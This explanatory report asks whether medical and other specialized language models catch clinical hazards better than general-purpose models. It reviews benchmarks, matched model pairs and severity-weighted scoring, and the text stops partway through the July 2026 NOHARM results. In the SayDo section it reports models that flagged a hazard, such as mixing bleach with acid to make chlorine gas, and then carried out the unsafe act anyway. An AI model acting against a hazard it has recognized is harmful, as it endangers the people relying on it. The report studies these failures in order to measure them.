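# Whether domain-specialized AI models recognize specialist hazards better than general-purpose models

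## What is a specialized model, and what counts as recognizing a hazard?

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large collection of text. The best-known are general-purpose models, which developers train for all subjects. The strongest of these at any given time are called frontier models. Other models and products serve a single field, often medicine, law or chemistry, and their makers tend to present them as the safer choice in that field. Safety in such work includes hazard recognition, which means noticing that an action or plan, or the lack of one, could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone asked.

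AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, can already work inside medical records. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agents worked in a functioning health-record system, where they could read charts and order drugs and tests. An agent with this access could mistake secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the pituitary gland fails to signal the adrenal glands to make cortisol, for the primary form, in which the adrenal glands themselves fail. It might then recommend fludrocortisone, which is standard for the primary form because the damaged glands also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and water. A patient with the secondary form generally still makes aldosterone and does not need the drug, which can cause high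 blood pressure, low potassium and fluid overload. The recommendation would not look odd to a lay reader, because fludrocortisone does treat the primary form of adrenal insufficiency.

Doctors no longer review every prescription renewal before it is issued. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Utah has let an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions since January 2026, and that in March eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes the pilot's design, in which company physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals are issued and the next 1,000 afterward. After that, the system works alone and refers a request to a clinician only when its own rules require it. The scale is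 still small, with the AI completing fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. But once the reviews stop, there may be no human to catch a hazard that the system misses.

Whether a system built for medicine would catch the fludrocortisone error more reliably than a general-purpose model depends on what "built for" means and what counts as catching the error. The same is true of hazards in a chemist's procedure or a lawyer's contract.

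### Ways to specialize a system

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical systems by whether their builders change those weights.

Continued pretraining changes a finished general model's weights by training it further to predict the next word, now on journal articles, clinical guidelines or patient records. One medical model, EHR-R1, was trained this way on 3.5 million longitudinal patient records. Supervised fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it uses examples that pair a question or task with a good answer for the model to imitate. Physicians write some of these examples. Because their time is expensive, many projects have a stronger general model write the examples instead, so a "medical" model may have learned much of its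 reasoning, and perhaps some blind spots, from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

In preference training, experts or a program used in their place compare or score answers, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style among the usual targets. A developer could also reward volunteered warnings at this stage, but preference training on medical data doesn't necessarily do so. A model given any of these kinds of further training in one field is a fine-tuned specialist, and the model it came from is its base model.

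Retrieval normally does not change the model's weights. The system searches a curated library of guidelines, drug databases or case law and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which answers from them. This report calls such a product a retrieval tool. Builders can also add other tools, such as a calculator, a patient-record search or a code interpreter for arithmetic, and write detailed standing instructions. In this report, "specialized system" means either a fine-tuned specialist or a retrieval tool.

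Specialization through training and specialization through retrieval can overlap. Some developers train a model to decide when to search, which changes its weights to support retrieval. *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar approach to tools in Toolformer, a 2023 model that learned during training where to insert calls to calculators, calendars and search engines.

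Buyers cannot always tell which model a specialized product runs on. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) notes that many vendors do not disclose the base model and that hospitals are introducing chatbots that run on general-purpose models. Documentation is also incomplete for some openly downloadable models. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) examined ten medical language models and listed the training data for two of them as "undisclosed". A headline about medical AI beating general AI may therefore describe a comparison between two general-purpose models, only one of which had access to a library of reference documents.

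Each method could help with hazards in a different way. In the adrenal case, a library would help only if the agent looked up the right disease. An agent that has already decided the patient has primary insufficiency will search for its treatment and find pages that recommend fludrocortisone. Further training might make the misreading less likely, but only if the examples included the distinction and the model learned to apply it to a messy chart.

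### Four abilities that studies often mix

Much of the evidence for medical models comes from exams. MedQA, a common benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. The questions supply the relevant facts and candidate answers, so the model never has to work out that something needs attention. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional knowledge tests as saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the top for the tests to separate them. Ren and colleagues built a test from real hospital data and found a pronounced gap between exam scores and accuracy on clinical decisions. The errors in *PhysicianBench* may explain part of this gap. The two strongest agents rarely reached wrong conclusions. More often, they were broadly right but omitted a detail such as a dose, a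 monitoring plan or a safety caveat. A medical knowledge benchmark would treat such an answer as nearly correct, even though the missing detail may be what mattered for the patient.

A model told to look for hazards can detect that one exists without identifying it correctly or recommending the right remedy. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model, could find medication problems in the records of 277 English patients. The model flagged all 206 patients in whom an expert clinician found a problem and did not flag 59 of the 71 in whom the clinician found none. But it got both the problems and the remedy fully right in only 46.9% of patients. In one case it recognized that amitriptyline was adding to a patient's risk but advised stopping it at once instead of tapering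 the dose. Of 178 classified failures, 25 were factual mistakes; the others came from misjudging the patient, the health service or the order of steps. The clinician saw the model's output while reviewing each record, which probably raised the agreement between them, so the 100% detection rate is best treated as an upper estimate.

Raising a danger that falls outside the assigned task is harder. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology descriptions, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated critical finding such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung under pressure that can kill within minutes. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, four general-purpose models mentioned the critical one nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet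 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The descriptions were the same and the models could evidently identify the finding, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the omissions. Model size did not explain them either. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 left the finding out of every valid response to the narrower requests, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of them. Shin generated the cases from templates and used two of the tested models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to grade the replies, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The experiment also included no medical models, so it remains unclear whether specialist training narrows the gap or widens it by giving models more practice with narrow questions.

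The relevant failures are errors of omission, where a model leaves out an action or warning whose absence can cause harm, and errors of commission, where it recommends or takes a harmful action. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health agents that talk with patients, found both. Some agents omitted crisis resources in a mental-health emergency, and others told a patient to stop methotrexate immediately without advising them to check with a clinician.

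Refusal means declining a request that the model judges harmful, such as one for help making a poison. It protects against malicious users, whereas the patient in the adrenal case needs protection from an honest mistake in legitimate work. A model may refuse every question that mentions a nerve agent and still miss that a student's cleanup procedure will release a toxic gas. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a fine-tuned model may recognize a hazard and still help with a harmful request.

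A model may identify a hazard and still act unsafely. *SayDo* (2026) tested frontier models in chat and in simulated robot control. In 73% of the episodes that ended in an unsafe act, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid generates chlorine gas, planned to pour it and mention the hazard afterward, and did so. *GrandGuard* (2026) compared hazard recognition with response safety for chatbots that serve older people. Most models labeled at least 60% of the test prompts as unsafe when asked directly, but the share of safe answers to those prompts ranged from 22.6% to 89.8%. A study that only tests whether a model can recognize hazards will tend to overestimate how safely it behaves.

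### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whichever ability a study tests, it has to count two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real hazards that a model catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags anyway. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

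F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In counts, that is twice the hits divided by the sum of the false alarms, the misses and twice the hits.

Suppose two models each check the same 1,000 medication orders, 20 of which are dangerous. Model A flags 18 of the dangerous orders and 98 harmless ones. Model B flags 14 of the dangerous orders and 10 harmless ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
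|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders caught | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Harmless orders flagged | 98 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Precision | 16% | 58% |
| F1 | 36 ÷ 136 = 0.265 | 28 ÷ 44 = 0.636 |
| Cost at 100 per miss, 1 per false alarm | 200 + 98 = 298 | 600 + 10 = 610 |

Model B scores far higher than model A on F1, but F1 treats missed hazards and false alarms as equally bad, and in a pharmacy a missed hazard is worse. Model A does less total harm than B only when a miss is more than 22 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, A does less than half as much harm as B. Normand and colleagues note the same limitation in their own scoring and suggest that penalizing misses more heavily could better reflect the harm. Some studies also weight each mistake by its severity.

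The cost figures also count the ninety-eighth false alarm the same as the first. Model A raises more than five false warnings for every true one, and a pharmacist who has dismissed many in a row may dismiss the next one even if it is correct. If that happens often enough, the model's 90% detection rate will overstate the share of dangerous orders that are stopped.

High sensitivity alone proves little, because a model that flags every order catches all 20. To account for this, Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of an agent's work, planted a single clinical error in a copy of each, and had six language models judge both versions. The score is the percentage of faulty copies flagged minus the percentage of correct originals flagged. Models that saw only the agent's final answer scored about zero. They flagged 56% of the correct originals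 and about the same share of the faulty copies, so their flags were not evidence that they had recognized the errors.

Precision also depends on how common the hazard is. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of actions were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct; if 5% were faulty, 63% would be. Hazards are usually far more common in test sets than in ordinary work. In the English medication study, nearly three quarters of the patients had a real problem, and 94.5% of the flags were correct. If only 2% of patients had a problem, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, roughly one flag in nine would be correct.

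### What a fair comparison holds constant

When a specialized system and a general-purpose model get different scores, the cause may be specialization, but it may also be size or age. Jeong and colleagues point to a public leaderboard on which Llama-3-8B, a small general model, outscored a medical model with 70 billion parameters from the year before. If only one of the two systems can look things up, the test also measures the effect of that access. A specialized model may also have been trained on the test material. Three of the ten medical models in the study by Jeong and colleagues had been trained on exam collections that researchers use for evaluation, and the team left them out of that part of the analysis.

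Giving every model the same prompt can favor one side of the comparison. When Wu and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for complete recommendations, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical retrieval tools got worse, probably because those tools already have standing instructions of their own. Jeong and colleagues instead chose the best prompt for each model separately and then checked whether the remaining difference could be due to chance.

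The cleanest way to isolate the effect of specialist training is to compare a fine-tuned specialist with its own base model. The two have the same architecture and size, so the main difference between them is the further training. However, the comparison measures only what this training adds to the base model's earlier training, and *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that general training datasets often include articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature.

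A hospital choosing software instead needs to know which current product gives safer advice, with its library, interface and hidden instructions included. Only a direct comparison of products can show this. Such a comparison does not explain why one product did better, and its result may no longer hold after the next release. The best choice may also depend on the task. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at an academic research center, told Spichak that he uses the retrieval tool OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases.

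The two questions can have very different answers, as MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of its general model Gemma 3 27B, shows. Normand and colleagues ran both models on their medication reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, MedGemma scored 0.239 and Gemma 0.196, so the medical training helped. But both scored below two general models, gpt-oss-20b, which is smaller and scored 0.334, and gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.459. Ghafouri tested the same pair on spotting planted errors, and there Gemma did better, separating faulty from correct records with a score of 0.81 to MedGemma's 0.73. The first task requires finding problems in a long patient history and proposing a remedy, while the second requires checking a short log of actions, and a benefit in one evidently need not carry over to the other.

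In the medication study, the clinician had reviewed only gpt-oss-120b's output, and the same model then condensed those reviews into the answer key for all the others. This may have raised gpt-oss-120b's score relative to the other models, but it gave neither model in the matched pair, MedGemma and Gemma, an obvious advantage over the other.

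## Does specialist training add knowledge, or only vocabulary and exam scores?

In 2019 researchers built specialist language models by continuing the pretraining of BERT, a small language model from Google, on biomedical papers and hospital notes. Jeong and colleagues recount that the resulting models, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, did better at tasks such as picking out medical concepts in patient reports and finding links between genes and diseases in abstracts. Much larger models followed. In 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, trained on a mix of financial and general text, and Google adapted a general model into Med-PaLM 2, which scored well on licensing-exam questions.

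GPT-4, a general-purpose model, weakened the case for specialized medical models within months. By the end of 2023, Microsoft researchers had raised its MedQA score above Med-PaLM 2's by prompting alone, changing the instructions and examples in the input but not the model's weights. *MedTextWeaver* (2026), which presents a system for editing medical text, cites a 2025 report by Kim and Yoon in which GPT-4 outscored both doctors and the medical models Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B. *MedTextWeaver* left medical models out of its own tests for this reason. But GPT-4 is almost certainly far larger than a model with 7 billion parameters, so matched pairs of models are a better guide to what medical training adds.

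### Medical models on journal cases

In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024), Dorfner, Dada and colleagues compared medical and general-purpose models on 347 multiple-choice cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and 140 from JAMA. They chose cases that developers had probably not used to fine-tune the medical models, and they expected those models to score higher. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the medical model's score first in each pair.

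| Medical model | General model | JAMA cases | NEJM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 66.4 / 65.0 | 74.1 / 74.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9 / 57.1 | 30.0 / 64.3 |
| Med42-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | 52.9 / 45.7 | 56.5 / 43.5 |
| ClinicalCamel-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | 49.3 / 45.7 | 38.9 / 43.5 |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 53.6 / 52.1 | 46.7 / 46.4 |
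| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.9 / 52.1 | 37.2 / 46.4 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 12.9 / 44.3 | 4.9 / 26.8 |

Med42-70B is the one clear exception, with a 13-point lead on the NEJM cases that is too large to be due to chance. Its training data included the MedQA and MedMCQA exam collections, so practice with multiple-choice questions may explain part of the lead.

The largest gaps in the table reflect more than medical training. Jeong and colleagues list plain Llama-3-8B as the base model of OpenBioLLM-8B, but Dorfner and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had also trained to follow instructions. The 34-point gap on the NEJM cases therefore combines the effect of the medical training with the lack of Meta's instruction training. OpenBioLLM-70B was built from the Instruct model it was compared with, and the two score nearly the same.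 BioMistral-7B was built from version 0.1 of Mistral's model but compared with version 0.2.

Some of the low scores also look more like failures to answer than wrong answers. Meditron-7B scored 4.9% on the NEJM cases, where guessing among five options would score 20%. The researchers had already rearranged its prompt because its first replies were incomprehensible.

The well-matched 70B pair did differ on tasks closer to hospital work. In a test on long fictional patient records, OpenBioLLM-70B and its base were about equally accurate when the record contained the answer, at 80.2% and 81.7%. When the record lacked the answer and the model should have said so, OpenBioLLM-70B was right 62.9% of the time and its base 91.7%. A model with this weakness might report that a patient has no drug allergies when nobody had asked the patient about them. In another test, which required diagnosis codes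 for discharge summaries, 73.7% of the medical model's codes were real, compared with 93.9% of the base model's. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that medical training may help most where a task needs deep specialist knowledge, but their own coding result is evidence against this. The journal version of the study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2025), again reports that the medical models were more prone to invent information.

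### Choosing the best prompt for each model

Jeong and colleagues chose a separate prompt for each model in their comparison. Their conference paper, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, covered seven medical language models, and a later extended version covered ten.

For each model and each set of questions, they generated ten random prompt layouts and added a standard one. They combined these eleven layouts with ten different sets of three worked examples, giving 110 possible prompts. They tried each prompt on up to 500 practice questions, then used that model's most accurate prompt on separate test questions. For the tests without worked examples, they searched over the layouts only. To check whether a difference within a pair could be due to chance, they randomly resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. They counted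 a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of these results lay entirely on one side of zero.

On exam-style questions without worked examples, the medical models beat their base models in 9.0% of comparisons, tied in 56.2% and lost in 34.8%. The researchers then loosened the analysis by choosing the prompt that suited the medical model, giving the base model the same prompt, and counting any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. The medical models won 74.2% of these comparisons, with the same weights and the same questions.

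The choice of prompt can reverse a result even under the same statistical test. With worked examples and a prompt chosen separately for each model, ClinicalCamel-70B won none of its comparisons with its base model on exam-style questions and lost 36.4% of them. When both models received the prompt that suited ClinicalCamel, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one set of questions, the layouts that suited the two models differed mainly in their headings, which were "\*\*Question\*\*=" for ClinicalCamel and "### Question:" for its base. A developer who tunes the prompt while building a medical model and then runs the base model on the same prompt can therefore measure an improvement that comes only from the layout suiting the medical model better.

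Some of the medical models' losses also came from the form of their answers. Jeong and colleagues repeated the tests but allowed each model to output only the letter of one of the options. On exam-style questions without worked examples, the share of losses fell from 34.8% to 14.6% and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%, though ties remained by far the most common result. Many of the models had evidently retained knowledge that they failed to express in the required form.

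The extended version added eight sets of questions about real clinical notes, which are closer to the setting where a model might have to notice a hazard. Without worked examples, the medical models won 28% of comparisons and lost 36%. ClinicalCamel-70B and the first version of Med42-70B did very well, with no losses, but their base model, Llama-2-70B, had no instruction training and may not have produced a proper answer. When three worked examples showed the base model what was wanted, ClinicalCamel won none of its three comparisons and lost two, while Med42 still won two. Across all ten pairs, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7% with these examples.

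Medical pretraining might still prepare a model for later training on a particular task. The researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. On exam-style questions, the medical models then won 53.8% of comparisons and lost none, although the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. The extra pretraining therefore gave a small benefit after fine-tuning, mainly on exams.

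These models date from 2023 and 2024. All the questions had fixed answer options, so the study provides little evidence about whether a medical model would volunteer a warning in open-ended advice.

### Specialist terms

A model could get better at medical language without getting better at medical decisions. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested language skill directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a medical version of it, UltraMedical. In the first task, the models had to choose the right definition of a term in a sentence from a patient record, such as "hydromyelia", from five similar definitions. In the second, they had to decide whether a word in such a sentence was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand.

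The general model chose the correct definition 76.1% of the time and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The general model also led at spotting jargon, by 58.8% to 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%. Nearly all of that gap came from ordinary words that UltraMedical labeled as jargon, such as "tablet" and "addiction". Among the cases where only one model was right, UltraMedical made 367 of these errors and the general model made one, while the general model missed 196 real jargon terms that UltraMedical caught. With 1,495 words of each type in the test, UltraMedical's sensitivity was about 13 percentage points higher and its false-alarm rate about 24 points higher. UltraMedical seems to have a lower threshold for calling a word specialist, but seems no better at telling jargon from ordinary words. Its high-confidence answers were also right less often than its confidence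 implied.

The answer key makes the second result less certain. All the words came from a collection in which experts had marked terms that would be hard for readers with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to a non-medical definition in Wiktionary. UltraMedical classified "addiction" as jargon, which matched the experts' original label.

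The researchers also looked inside the two models. A model of this type contains many small components, each of which adds something to the score of every possible answer. The total score can be written as

score(answer) = w₁c₁(answer) + w₂c₂(answer) + … + wₙcₙ(answer)

where cⱼ is the direct contribution of component j and wⱼ is its weight, which is 1 in the unaltered model. This makes it possible to measure how accurate each component would be by itself. Largely the same components were the most accurate in both models. Keng and Sun then adjusted only the weights w to improve performance on the jargon-spotting task. This raised UltraMedical's score from 53.1% to 56.1%, mostly by silencing two components that pushed it toward the answer "jargon", and slightly lowered the general model's score. They conclude that the medical training had amplified existing tendencies and had not reorganized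 what the model knew. The method captures only direct contributions, however, and the study covers a single pair of small models.

Neither task required a model to use a term in a decision. A model can define "adrenal insufficiency" correctly and still misread a chart that indicates the secondary form. The study therefore removes one reason to expect medical models to recognize hazards better, which was that they understand medical language better, but it did not test hazard recognition.

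Other work also suggests that medical training changes how a model writes. Santhosh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare* that ChatDoctor, a medical model, was strongest at summarizing clinical notes, while general-purpose models answered more exam questions correctly. They scored the summaries by their similarity to reference texts, so a summary can score well for clinical phrasing even when it gets a fact wrong. The models also differed in size and age.

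*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used language models to grade the advice that three medical models and their three general counterparts gave to patients. Average risk was nearly the same for all six, between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5. In two of the three pairs, the medical model gave less risky advice about doses but was more often overconfident than its general counterpart. The researchers think these two models picked up a confident style from continued pretraining on biomedical text. The third medical model, a version of Med42 trained on clinical instructions, also gave less risky dosing advice but showed no increase in overconfidence. Patients may be less likely to check advice that sounds confident, so medical training may have affected safety even though average risk barely differed.

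### Why specialist training may add so little

One likely reason is that the base model has already seen most of the specialist text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), seven times as many as Llama 2. Dorfner and colleagues think the training data very likely included nearly all the biomedical text freely available online. If so, more training on public journal articles would add little, but private hospital records or paywalled papers could still contain something new. Jeong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they fine-tuned each medical model and its base model on exam questions, the medical models built on Llama 3 tended to beat their base models less often than those built on older models did. Neither team tested the explanation directly, for example by training the same base model with and without text it had never seen.

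Further training can also damage abilities that the base model had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen because the weights that store medical facts also support reading, reasoning and following instructions. Dorfner and colleagues found a hint of it, as models with continued pretraining fell further behind than models with only supervised fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because BioMistral-7B, one of the models with continued pretraining, was compared with a newer model than its own base. OpenBioLLM-70B's difficulty in recognizing missing information is better evidence, because that pair of models was properly matched. Forgetting matters for safety because catching a hazard often depends on general skills, such as reading a whole record carefully and noticing what is missing from it.

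Training on exam questions can easily raise exam scores without improving much else. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of accuracy and energy use, fine-tuning raised the average score of the general model Qwen3-14B on medical question sets from 74.7% to 81.0%. But when Ren and colleagues tested models on a benchmark they had built from real hospital data, several medical models with strong gains on exams did worse than the models they were based on. They suggest that the training data, which came largely from exams or from other models, did not reflect the complexity of real records. One of the medical models that did worse was the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, which also provides some of the best evidence that medical training adds something.

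### What MedGemma gained and lost

In the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google's researchers compared MedGemma with its base model, Gemma 3. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) added more tasks. The table shows selected results for the original MedGemma from both reports. All scores are out of 100, and most are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Size | MedGemma | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
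| MedQA exam questions | 4B | 64.4 | 50.7 |
| Harder exam questions from a set not used in training (MedXpertQA) | 27B | 25.7 | 15.7 |
| Diagnosing simulated patients based on hospital records | 27B | 46.0 | 35.2 |
| Questions about hospital discharge summaries | 27B | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| Extracting data from laboratory reports (F1) | 4B | 50 | 61 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro) | 27B | 60.2 | 67.5 |
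| Classifying microscope images of tissue | 4B | 69.8 | 37.1 |
| Finding conditions on chest X-rays from a collection not used in training (F1) | 4B | 48.1 | 32.6 |

Part of MedGemma's gain on MedQA probably comes from practice with the exam's format. Google trained it on 9,275 practice questions from MedQA, more than 180,000 from MedMCQA, and 200,000 artificial questions that a larger model had written using such questions as examples. The size of the gain also depends on the test conditions. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) ran compressed versions of both 4B models with identical prompts and found a gain of 6.8 percentage points, about half of the 13.7 in Google's report. For the 27B models, Google reports that MedGemma scored 87.7% on MedQA and its general-purpose counterpart 74.9%, but MedGemma used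 extra computation on each question (test-time scaling). In the later report, a version of MedGemma 27B scored 85.3% with a single attempt per question, so the extra computation probably explains only a small part of the lead.

Familiarity with exam format cannot easily explain the result with simulated patients, where the model had to question the patient, order tests and name a diagnosis from incomplete information. GPT-4o played the patient and graded the diagnoses. MedGemma 27B solved about 22 more of the 200 cases than Gemma did, which suggests that medical training added knowledge or improved the model's ability to apply it. The gain on MedXpertQA supports this, although those questions are still multiple-choice. MedGemma's small lead over Gemma in the English medication reviews also supports it, but its results on discharge summaries and on the test by Ren and colleagues do not. Medical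 training can therefore improve clinical reasoning in some settings, but a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in another.

MedGemma also lost some abilities, even though Google mixed general data into its training to prevent this. Besides the drop on MMLU Pro, it became worse at copying test names, results and units from laboratory reports into a structured form. The worst result was on 56 artificial reports, where the 27B version scored 5 and Gemma scored 52. For MedGemma 1.5, Google added laboratory reports to the training data, and the 4B model's score on those 56 reports rose from 25 to 64, while its base model scored 41. A model that misreads a potassium level cannot warn anyone about it, so such a loss could cancel out a gain in medical knowledge.

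A specialist model's gain on text can also disappear when it is compared with a newer general-purpose model. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size released about half a year after Gemma 3, scored 76.8% on MedQA, while MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 69.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 95.1%.

MedGemma's clearest gains are in reading medical images. Google trained the part of the model that processes images on more than 33 million medical images paired with text, most of them microscope images from an internal collection. A general model has probably seen most public medical text but is unlikely to have seen much of this material. The two medical vision models that Jeong and colleagues tested were trained mainly on published articles and textbooks, and showed no consistent improvement over the general models they were built on. MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 70.0% on the tissue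 images, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 59.1%, though Gemini was better at identifying skin conditions. On *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), a benchmark for explaining medical images to experts and laypeople, MedGemma 27B scored 67.2, above Claude Opus 4.7 (64.1) and GPT-5.5 (60.6) but below Gemini 2.5 Flash (70.6).

A model that reads images better may still fail to convey how serious a finding is. In one example from the first MedGemma report, the 4B model correctly identified a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray and added that there was "a possible nodule in the right upper lobe". The radiologist had seen multiple nodules in that lung and considered them highly suspicious for metastatic cancer.

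## On real clinical cases, do specialized tools miss fewer dangers than frontier models?

When a family doctor asks a specialist for a plan, the danger often lies in something the plan leaves out. Wu and colleagues built NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) to measure that kind of danger. In the first version, released in December 2025, the best specialized tool and the best general-purpose models scored about level. In a thoroughly revised version released in July 2026, four retrieval tools made for clinicians all scored above the best general-purpose models. This is some of the strongest evidence that specialized systems miss fewer dangers, although a study in Nature Medicine the same year ranked general models first.

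### From consultations to rated actions

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks about a patient and a specialist answers after reading the chart. The researchers started with 16,399 consultations and kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's reply. Three physicians chose 149 candidates from these. Specialists then reviewed the candidates, and a single objection was enough to reject a case. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, neurology and infectious diseases.

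ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the public repository of the research network behind NOHARM, gives an example of the answer a system should produce. The patient has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. The plan refers the patient urgently to an allergy specialist and holds the next dose until the specialist clears it. A plan that made the referral but didn't mention the next dose would still seem sensible, but the patient might receive the drug again before anyone had investigated the reaction.

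To score such plans, the researchers needed a list of reasonable and unreasonable actions a doctor might take in each case. They asked eight language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for good and bad recommendations, then merged duplicates among the 17,278 they received. This left 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings.

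The raters used a scale from 1 to 9 that combines two established methods. The first, from the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, rates whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Low scores mean the action is inappropriate, middle scores that its value is uncertain, and high scores that it is appropriate. The second, from the World Health Organization, grades the harm from doing an inappropriate action or omitting an appropriate one as mild, moderate or severe. In a simple urinary tract infection, for example, a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back are appropriate, while opioids or an emergency room visit are not.

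An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. Otherwise it drops to moderate, so the benchmark's counts of severe errors are conservative. The raters mostly agreed. For 95.5% of the actions on which they reached a clear verdict for or against, their scores fell within a three-point band, such as 7, 8 and 9.

The July version adds 1,000 altered copies of the cases, an average of ten each. According to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), a post from the company behind one of the tested tools, the copies test whether a system's advice stays consistent when the same case is worded differently. A tool that catches a danger in one wording and misses it in another is less safe than its best answer suggests. The copies add no new medical problems, so the benchmark still covers only 100.

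### How the score weights severity

The systems answer in free text, as they would for a doctor. Several language models then act as judges and compare each answer with the physicians' ratings. The main score in the July version is a severity-weighted F1, in which a mild error counts 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. It can be written as

F1 = 2H ÷ (2H + O + C)

where H is the total weight of the appropriate actions in the plan, O the weight of the appropriate actions it omits, and C the weight of the harmful actions it recommends. With every weight set to 1, this is the ordinary F1.

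Suppose a case has three appropriate actions. Omitting either of the first two would cause mild harm, and omitting the third would cause severe harm, so their weights total 1 + 1 + 24 = 26.

| Plan | Ordinary F1 | Weighted recall | Weighted precision | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mild actions, severe one omitted | 0.80 | 2/26 = 0.08 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Severe action only, both mild ones omitted | 0.50 | 24/26 = 0.92 | 1 | 0.96 |
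| All three, plus one moderately harmful action | 0.86 | 1 | 26/34 = 0.76 | 0.87 |

The first plan contains two of the three right actions and no wrong ones, so it would score well above the second on an ordinary F1. Its weighted score is close to zero because the action it left out was the one that is dangerous to miss. This weighting is sensible for a study of hazards, but it also means that a plan can score high despite many small omissions.

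The weights are a judgment, since no one can measure how many mild harms equal a severe one. Wu and colleagues chose the lowest weights that reached a rank correlation of 0.95 in a sensitivity analysis, apparently to keep the ranking of the systems from depending much on the exact numbers.

### The July 2026 results

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical retrieval tools: AMBOSS's LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. If a doctor had followed every recommendation exactly, the share of cases with potential for severe harm would have ranged from 2.9% for LiSA to 24.6% for the worst system. Doing nothing in every case would have made that share 37%.

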